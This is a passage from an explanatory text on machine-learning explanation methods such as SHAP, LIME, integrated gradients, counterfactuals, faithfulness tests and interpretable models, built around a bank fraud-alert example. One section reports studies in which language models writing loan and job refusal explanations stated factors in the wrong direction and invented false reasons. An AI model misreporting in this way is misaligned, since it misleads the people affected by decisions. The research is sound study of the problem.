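The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the case and the baseline, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Symmetry requires equal attributions for inputs that always contribute equally, and the dummy axiom requires zero for an input that never changes the payoff. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a similar list that includes consistency. Consistency requires that an input's attribution not fall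 if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the tool weights the copies differently. Their weights make the formula match the model exactly at the original and the baseline. For the alert, the formula is 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.3B, which is right for the first and last rows of the table and 0.2 too high for the other two.

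The bank could tell the analyst that the payment scored 0.7 more than an ordinary payment to a known payee, and that SHAP divides this difference into 0.4 for the payee and 0.3 for the amount. She could easily add 0.4 to the baseline's 0.1, get 0.5, and conclude that a new payee is enough to raise an alert, when such a payment scores only 0.3. SHAP splits the AB term equally between the two facts, and she can't tell this from the numbers 0.4 and 0.3.

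### The choice of baseline is a choice of question

With a different baseline, the same alert gets different Shapley values:

| Compared with | New payee | Large amount | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee, ordinary amount | 0.4 | 0.3 | Why does this score more than a routine payment? |
| Known payee, large amount | 0.6 | 0 | Why does this score more than other large payments to known payees? |
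| New payee, ordinary amount | 0 | 0.5 | Why does this score more than other first payments of an ordinary size? |
| A sample of past payments | 0.37 | 0.29 | Why does this score more than average? |

The last row assumes a sample of 100 payments, of which 80 were routine, 10 had only a new payee, 8 had only a large amount, and 2 had both. The software calculates the attribution against each payment and averages the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that this is generally the correct way to use a group of references, rather than first averaging them into a single typical case.

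All four rows are correct. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore interpret attributions as contrastive explanations, which account for the difference between a case and some alternative. People also explain things to each other this way, according to research reviewed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

If the analyst's queue consists of large payments, mostly to known payees, the second row may suit her best. The bank could then tell her that the new payee accounts for the whole difference of 0.6 from a large payment to a known payee. The amount gets zero only because the reference payment was just as large, but she might think it didn't matter, when an ordinary amount would have cancelled the alert. Similarly, when *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares a person of average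 height and weight with the average person, both features get zero.

Software that compares a case with past data also needs a rule for switching an input off. It can replace the input's value with values from any past case, or only from past cases that match this one on the inputs still switched on. Using only matching cases gives *conditional* Shapley values, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as standard. However, these values can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model ignores lifting ability and recommends every male applicant and no women. In their data all the good lifters are men, so knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals his sex. For a man who lifts well, the conditional method gives 0.05 each to sex and lifting ability. Using values from any past case gives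 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability.

Conditional values can mislead an operator, who needs to know which facts the system used. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) reports this problem in a real linear model of diabetes, where seven of ten inputs had no effect on the prediction but still received credit. Values from any past case avoid this, but they can create combinations of inputs that never occur in practice, which may reduce fidelity in a different way.

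Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the existence of so many versions of the Shapley value makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". The axioms determine the division only after somebody has chosen the baseline and the rule for missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, extend this point to the whole family of methods, arguing that no attribution is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the assumptions with the result. Even adding the words "compared with a routine payment" to the analyst's screen would help, because they state the baseline.

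### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as an input changes slightly. Developers can compute gradients quickly for a neural network, but a gradient used directly as an explanation can miss an input that affected the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which a score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although this input is the only reason the score isn't 0.

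Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα.

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. On the line from a routine payment to the alert, A and B both equal α. The gradient for A is 0.2 + 0.4α, which integrates to 0.4, and the gradient for B is 0.1 + 0.4α, which integrates to 0.3. If the baseline is a large payment to a known payee, the payee gets 0.6 and the amount gets 0. The attributions match the Shapley values for both baselines, so the bank could tell the analyst the same things as before.

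Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line between the start and end points, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

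The line from a routine payment to the alert passes through payees who are 30% new, although a payee is either new or not. The method suits images better, because a pixel can have any brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where it highlights a few pixels that appear to be lesions. Their baseline is a black image, but a doctor might prefer a comparison with a healthy retina, which could highlight other pixels. The method also needs a model with usable gradients, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that this excludes ensembles of decision trees.

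### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To find such a statement, software searches for an input x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

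as small as possible. The first part penalises missing the desired score y′, and the second penalises distance from the real case x. The software raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This tends to produce changes in only a few inputs, which keeps the statement short.

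No search is necessary for the alert. The score would be 0.2 with a known payee and 0.3 with an ordinary amount, both below the threshold of 0.5. The bank could tell the analyst that the system would not have raised the alert if the customer had paid this payee before, or if the amount had been ordinary. She learns from the two statements together that the alert needed both the new payee and the unusual amount, which none of the attributions showed. She could not learn this from a tool that reported only one counterfactual, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several.

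Unlike attributions, which divide up the score, a counterfactual concerns the decision and so depends on the threshold. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.25, the attributions would stay the same, but an ordinary amount would no longer cancel the alert, because the resulting score of 0.3 would be above the threshold.

The answer depends on how the software measures distance and which values it allows. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades, and asked what changes to each student's data would produce an average prediction. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With a distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs, the search raised the grade average to an absurd 8.4 and the exam score to 20.6. After the researchers corrected for scale, it gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam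 score of 34.1. The search also gave race, recorded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until the researchers restricted it to 0 and 1. For the alert, a search without this restriction might similarly return a value between "new" and "not new" for the payee.

If the closest counterfactual changes a student's race, the prediction depended on race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. Similarly, a statement about the payee and the amount wouldn't rule out that a larger model had used the customer's nationality.

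If the "new" payee turns out to be an old supplier with a new account number, the model had the wrong input. The analyst can see from the first counterfactual that the model would not have raised the alert with the correct input.

### What the methods cost to run

These methods usually need many model runs or gradient calculations to explain one output. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. With a large image network it took about ten minutes. Newer hardware would be faster, but the time still grows with the number of copies and how long the model takes to run.

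Exact Shapley values require a score for every set of inputs, or 4 scores for two inputs, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. In practice, software either samples some of the sets or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the branches of decision trees to avoid scoring every set.

Integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for most networks, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and up to 1,000 for a translation system they tested. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline. For the alert, 20 steps give attributions of 0.41 and 0.31, which add up to 0.72 instead of 0.70. More steps bring the total closer. A counterfactual search takes about as much computation as any other optimisation, and Wachter and colleagues repeat it from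 several random starting points to avoid a poor answer. A bank that explains only its alerts, and not every payment, could probably run any of these methods.

### From numbers to a sentence

The simplest way to show an attribution on a screen is with a template. Software picks the inputs with the largest attribution values, looks up a phrase for each, and prints something like "Main factors: new payee, unusually large amount." This can't reverse the direction of a factor or invent a new one, but it can still mislead by leaving out the baseline. Percentages can make this worse. If the screen shows "new payee 57%, large amount 43%", the analyst may think that more than half the score would remain if the amount were ordinary, when it would actually fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

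Some developers now use a language model to write the text of the explanation. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which one layer is meant to keep the explanation faithful to the model and a language model rewords it for non-experts. Readers may well prefer the reworded version. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, reports that written narratives scored 0.79 for helping people make sense of a prediction, against 0.27 for the raw SHAP values. The narratives covered about 94% of the total attribution.

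Rewording can also introduce errors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education to the people affected. Each prompt contained the person's data, typical values for successful applicants, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. They then compared the explanations with the numbers, using another language model to extract the claims and checking a sample by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described the direction of an input's effect 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. Even the best model ranked the inputs correctly by importance only about 92% of the time.

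Most of the direction errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". In one dataset, having one to five years' work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations stated the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently reflecting an assumption that longer experience is better. More women than men had one to five years' experience, so the errors affected women more. When no important input supported the refusal, some models generated a false reason, such as that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". Others cited a student's poor health, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it.

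The payments analyst could run into the same problem. Suppose round amounts lower the alert score at her bank because most of them are rent payments. A language model might still list a round amount as a reason for the alert, since people often regard round sums as suspicious, and she would probably believe it for the same reason.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that tries to catch such errors. One language model writes the text, and another extracts each input's rank, direction and value from it. The system compares these with the SHAP output and sends any mismatches back for correction. This can make the text faithful to the SHAP values, but it can't check whether those values are faithful to the model or use a suitable baseline. If the analyst's note may later become evidence, a template that states the baseline seems safer than free text.

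### Why a true explanation can accompany a false alarm

Suppose the model receives the same inputs for two large payments to new payees and scores both at 0.8. One is from the importer paying its first foreign supplier, and the other is from a company that launders money. LIME (with the same settings and copies), SHAP and integrated gradients give both payments the same numbers, and the same counterfactuals apply to both. These methods use the model, the inputs and sometimes reference cases, but not information about whether a payment is actually money laundering, so they can't distinguish the correct alert from the false one.

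These explanations also don't show that the model's rule is a good one. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes only the system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality". Sarpong and Commey likewise distinguish attributions from causal effects in the world. For example, "the new payee raised the score" describes the model and doesn't show that payments to new payees are more likely to be criminal.

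A knowledgeable reader can sometimes use an explanation to reject an output, as with the wolves and the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues give another example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers and has nothing to do with either subject.

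The analyst can't reject her alert so easily, because it is sensible to flag a large first payment to a new payee, and the model's inputs don't include the contract and invoice that could clear the importer.

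## How faithful input-based explanations are

Anyone can check an explanation of the two-fact alert model against its table of four scores. A model with hundreds of inputs has no usable table, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if people knew which inputs mattered to such a model, they would not need to estimate the inputs' importance. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, randomising the model's weights, planting a shortcut for the model to learn, or comparing the explanations of similar cases.

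### Deleting the important inputs

If an explanation has found the inputs that mattered, the model's score should fall when a tester deletes them. Deleting part of an image usually means painting over pixels, and in a table it means replacing a value with a typical one. Researchers call the size of the fall *comprehensiveness*. A related test, *sufficiency*, deletes everything else and checks whether the score stays about the same.

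Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment 0.5 if the account is new or the customer's identity is unverified, and adds 0.4 if the money is also going abroad. A payment with all three features scores 0.9. One explanation names the foreign destination as the main factor, and another names the new account. Removing the foreign destination lowers the score to 0.5, but removing the new account leaves it at 0.9 because the identity is still unverified, so the first explanation does better on comprehensiveness. The second does better on sufficiency, because a payment with only a new account scores 0.5, while one with only a foreign destination scores 0.

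Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between these two measures, and between each of them and a third called infidelity. To measure infidelity, a tester makes random changes I to the inputs x and compares the change in the score s that the attributions φ predict with the change that occurs:

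E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ],

where E is the average over the random changes. After writing eight published measures in a common form, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that they test different claims. An explanation might claim that the score depends on certain inputs, or that those inputs are enough to produce it, and "main factor: new account" could mean either.

Some researchers only check that the attributions add up, but Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed to make them add up pass this check trivially. For SHAP and integrated gradients, passing therefore shows only that the software did the arithmetic correctly.

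Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues tested the effect on a standard image network that classified 76.68% of its test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't classify images so different from those it was trained on.

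One proposed test of a pixel ranking is to delete the top-ranked pixels from all the images and retrain the network before measuring its accuracy. In a small artificial dataset, only 4 of 16 inputs carried any information. A ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly anyway. With retraining, accuracy held up until those 12 were gone, showing that the ranking was the worst possible. On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a method called guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two variants that combined 15 noisy estimates did much better.

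But the explanation was about the original network, not the retrained one. If two inputs carry the same information, the new network can use whichever one remains, so deleting an input that the original network relied on may make no difference. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a workshop in 2026) reports that the test is also persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

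Recent work has not produced a neutral test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on the baseline, the values that replace the deleted inputs, so the choice of baseline affects the test as well as the explanation. *NObSP* (2026) treats no single measure as neutral between families of methods, and reports several along with their biases. A supplier that advertises a fidelity of 0.9 should therefore say which measure it used. The scale in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, runs from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.9 would not mean that 90% of the explanation is true.

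### Randomising the model's weights

Attributions for images usually appear as *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to the network's output. A map that highlights a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depended on the network at all. They replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until none were left. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change as those weights are replaced.

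Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions, changed when the trained network was replaced with a random one. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced almost the same map for both networks. Its maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes in a picture without using a model. A reader could find such an outline convincing because it follows the object, even though it shows almost nothing about why the network made its decision.

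The bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their ranking no longer correlated with the original. Many saliency maps show the size of each attribution without its sign, so the viewer can't see this change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise which label went with which picture. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps from a properly trained network.

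If an explanation map stays the same after everything the model learned is erased, it can't explain what the model learned. A change in the map is only weak evidence that it can, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

Failing a sanity check can also be misleading. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. Researchers still use the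 original procedure, for example to check a new image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Planting a known shortcut

The experiment with wolves and snow suggested that explanations can reveal the shortcuts a model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, after adding a hospital's tag to every training image from children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, the shortcut was stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class it was linked to. They compared these networks with normal ones, where it changed fewer than 10%.

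Attributions highlighted the tag when the tester supplied an image containing it, but they worked less well for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for networks that ignored it, which would be a false alarm. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. On those images, the explanations from the normal and defective networks were too similar to reveal the defect reliably.

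Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only from a method that tests for a named concept, and only when the shortcut was visible.

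*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that explanations do contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts, according to a statistical measure. That doesn't contradict the study of 200 people, because a statistical comparison can find differences that a person looking at one picture will miss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes such a comparison by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and testing whether the rankings differ between models. A developer could run this test before release, but an operator deals with one case at a time.

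A tester who plants a shortcut knows only roughly what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo and colleagues assumed that a perfect explanation would give all the credit to the tag. Adding the tag may be enough to change a prediction, but the network could still be using the bones as well. *Hide and Seek* (2026) partly addresses this by planting a coloured block in 0 to 100% of the training images and training a separate classifier at each level. An accurate method should give the real content less credit as the classifiers rely more on the block. However, a block or a tag is easier to locate in an image than many natural shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which might affect every pixel slightly.

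### Comparing similar cases

Suppose two payments differ by one euro and get the same score. If one explanation attributes the score to the amount and the other to the payee, the analyst will reasonably doubt both. Testers measure the stability of explanations by making small changes to the inputs and recording how much the attributions change.

The test assumes that the model treats similar cases similarly, but if the model has learned a sharp step at €10,000, the explanations for €9,999 and €10,001 should differ. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns that existing measures can penalise changes in attributions unfairly. These measures can also reward bad explanations, since a tool that printed "large amount" for every payment would be perfectly stable.

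Explanations may also change when the bank retrains its model. If two inputs are closely correlated, such as the age of an account and the age of the company that owns it, equally accurate models can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no single ranking of both inputs can match every such model. It reports that the input with the largest SHAP value changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. After an update, the analyst could therefore see a different main reason for an identical payment, and each reason could be accurate for the model running at the time.

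### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared which inputs ranked highest, their order, and the sign of each input's effect. They didn't compare the numbers themselves, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares are different quantities.

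Krishna and colleagues based measures on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that have the same rank in both. If one explanation lists payee, amount and country, and another lists amount, payee and time of day, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs gave the same word the same rank for less than 10% of the top words. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions very similarly, with a correlation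 of 0.90, while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, a model might compute a customer's score as 3 times the number of late payments plus 0.1 times the number of open accounts. For a customer with no late payments and five accounts, the gradient ranks late payments first, because one more would raise the score by 3. A method that multiplies each gradient by the input's value gives late payments zero, because this customer has none. Both methods describe the model correctly, and the model is simple enough for anyone to read. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed, even on a simple logistic regression.

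The way people chose between explanations is more worrying. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting pairs to 25 researchers and practitioners, who picked SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. Choosing by intuition selects for plausibility and could easily discard a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something odd. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two measured fidelity. (The often-quoted figure of 86% who had no principled method is 12 of these 14 people.)

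*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might help if it makes the model simpler, but two methods can also agree on a misleading answer. Shanklin and colleagues show that measures of fidelity also disagree with one another, so measuring fidelity isn't a complete solution either. With so many methods, settings and measures available, a provider can choose a combination that makes explanations look better than the model warrants.

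### The impossibility theorems

An operator who sees that the payment amount contributed strongly to an alert may infer that a slightly smaller payment would have scored lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can't support this inference on their own.

One input is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the case at hand be 1, and consider three models:

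| Behaviour of the score | At 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches 1 at 0.5, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches 1.2 at 0.8, then falls | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

The attributions must add up to the difference in score between the case and the baseline, so with a single input the attribution is 1 in every row. Yet lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 reduces the first score, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third. The gradient at the case differs between the models (1, 0 and −1) because it measures the effect of a small change from the current input, while the attribution measures the difference from the baseline.

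The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under three conditions. First, the method must be complete (its attributions add up as above) and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet this condition, but LIME and plain gradients fall outside the theorem. Second, the model's class must be rich enough that, whatever the model does near the case, the class also contains models that do the same there but follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't. Third, the baseline must include something outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the input must be able to take more than a few values. An amount in euros can, but the yes-or-no facts in the alert example can't.

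Now suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as "the score rises with the amount" and "the score stays flat". For any local behaviour and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show that some model in the class has both, because changing the model far from the case alters the attribution without affecting what happens nearby. Any rule for deciding from the attribution alone therefore satisfies

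specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

These are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 1.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a very simple family of curves outside the theorem's conditions, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to infer from attributions whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random on images. The image result matters less because the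 inputs were single pixels, and few people would ask what one pixel did. The tabular data, which included a credit-approval dataset, is closer to the analyst's work.

The theorem doesn't show that attributions are usually false, or that a user who knows more about the model can learn nothing from them. Nor does it show that questions about small changes are unanswerable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again on altered inputs. If the score can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random runs will find it with a probability of at least

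1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs find a change in one input 92% of the time. A similar result for ten inputs at once takes about 20,000 runs. That is a lot for one alert, but the analyst will rarely need to vary ten inputs together.

### Asking a narrower question

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, 2024) argue that an explanation is a statistic that summarizes a complicated function, and that people should interpret it as carefully as any other statistic. Two towns can have the same average income but very different numbers of poor people, even though both averages are correct. On this view, the attribution of 1 in the table correctly measures how much of the difference from the baseline the input accounts for, and the mistake is to use it as a forecast. Bordt and colleagues also complain that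 research papers hardly discuss which human questions their explanations answer.

Shanklin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the letters that American lenders send to people they refuse. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related inputs, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and gives the largest shares as the reasons in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure and leaves others open. The letters are meant to discourage discrimination, which requires them to reveal the real grounds for refusal, and to teach applicants where they fell short. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, testing what each change would do may be more useful than dividing the gap.

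Other researchers think the problem goes beyond interpretation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP scores mislead about which inputs matter, and calls for reassessing the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. *VARSHAP* (2025) instead proposes a more local version of the method, so that the model's behaviour on inputs far from the case being explained has less influence on the result.

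The statistical reply seems right about what attributions mean, but it helps an operator only if the screen states the question and somebody has tested the method for the way she uses it. Test results can differ between uses. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), researchers applied SHAP to 116 features taken from inside a network and then altered each feature directly. In their linear set-up, the attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the features' effects, but essentially none with the direction. Attributions like these might help a developer decide which features to examine first, but they would not justify telling anyone that a feature raised the score.

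The bank could run this kind of test on its own past alerts by changing the top-ranked fact in each one, running the model again and counting how often the alert disappeared. If that happened nearly every time, the analyst could safely read "main factor" as "no alert without this". If it didn't, the bank would do better to rerun the model this way for each new alert and show her whether the alert disappeared.

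## Models whose decisions can be read directly

The bank would have less to test if the analyst could read the alert model itself. Models simple enough to read this way are called inherently interpretable. Their explanations have perfect fidelity because the explanation is the calculation that produced the output.

### Trees, scorecards and additive models

A short decision tree reaches a decision through a series of questions, such as whether the account is less than six months old and then whether the money is going abroad. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points, which is too many to take in, but any single alert involves at most ten questions. A scorecard assigns points to each fact and adds them up.

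A *generalised additive model* (GAM) is a more flexible scorecard. For a yes-or-no outcome, its usual form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here p is the estimated probability that a payment is suspicious, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that training fits to a single input. The left side is zero when p is 0.5 and rises with p. Because each curve depends on only one input, the bank can draw it as a graph and read off the contribution of any value. For the analyst's payment, the contributions might be:

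| Input | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −4.0 |
| Age of account | 3 weeks | +1.6 |
| Time the money stayed in the account | 4 hours | +1.8 |
| Amount | €48,000 | +0.9 |
| Destination | Abroad | +0.7 |
| Age of company | 11 years | −0.4 |
| Total | | 0.6 |

A total of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of 65%. If the system raises an alert above 50%, any total above zero triggers one. The analyst can also work out counterfactuals by subtraction. If the curve for account age is at −0.3 for a two-year-old account, the same case with an account of that age would have had a total of −1.3 and a probability of 21%, so the system would not have raised an alert. This answer is exact and doesn't require running a search or choosing how to sample altered copies.

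A model with only these curves couldn't reproduce the earlier two-fact alert model, in which half the score came from a new payee and a large amount occurring together. Developers can add terms for chosen pairs of inputs, and with one such term the two-fact model can be read directly. The analyst would see the 0.4 for the combination on its own line, which LIME and SHAP couldn't show her.

### Rudin's argument

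In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A post-hoc explanation that always matched the original model could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and an operator can't tell which. Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs. Where many different models predict about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple, and people who can read a model find mistakes in it and in the data. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

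The first step applies to explanations that approximate a model, as LIME's do, but not to counterfactuals, which don't approximate anything. A counterfactual such as "There would have been no alert if the customer had paid this payee before" can be exactly true of a black box, and the bank can check it by running the model once. But it reveals little about the rest of the model, while a GAM's graphs show how the GAM would treat every payment.

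Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that can draw on more than 130 factors. A short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object. However, both methods are right only about two times in three, so their similar accuracy may partly reflect how hard rearrest is to predict.

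Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia study is better evidence, because some of its models predicted well. The model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death was a GAM with added terms for pairs of features. Asthma had its own term, so the developers could see the problem and remove it. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Their model scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for a simple linear model. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

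These results don't guarantee that the two kinds of model will be equally accurate on another dataset. A difference of half a percentage point would affect 500 decisions a year in a hospital system that makes 100,000, and critics who call a preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice" would want those patients counted. But a hospital can measure the difference by building both models. For tabular data, it seems reasonable to expect anyone who proposes the opaque model to do so first.

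Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and language. A GAM could give every pixel its own curve, but a pixel's brightness means nothing by itself, and the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. A word's meaning also depends on the words around it.

Readable models can also become too large to read in practice. A GAM with 600 terms is still intelligible in Zerilli's sense, since a person can inspect it one term at a time, but nobody would do that for each alert. The bank could show the analyst a summary of the ten largest terms, but the other 590 might together outweigh them.

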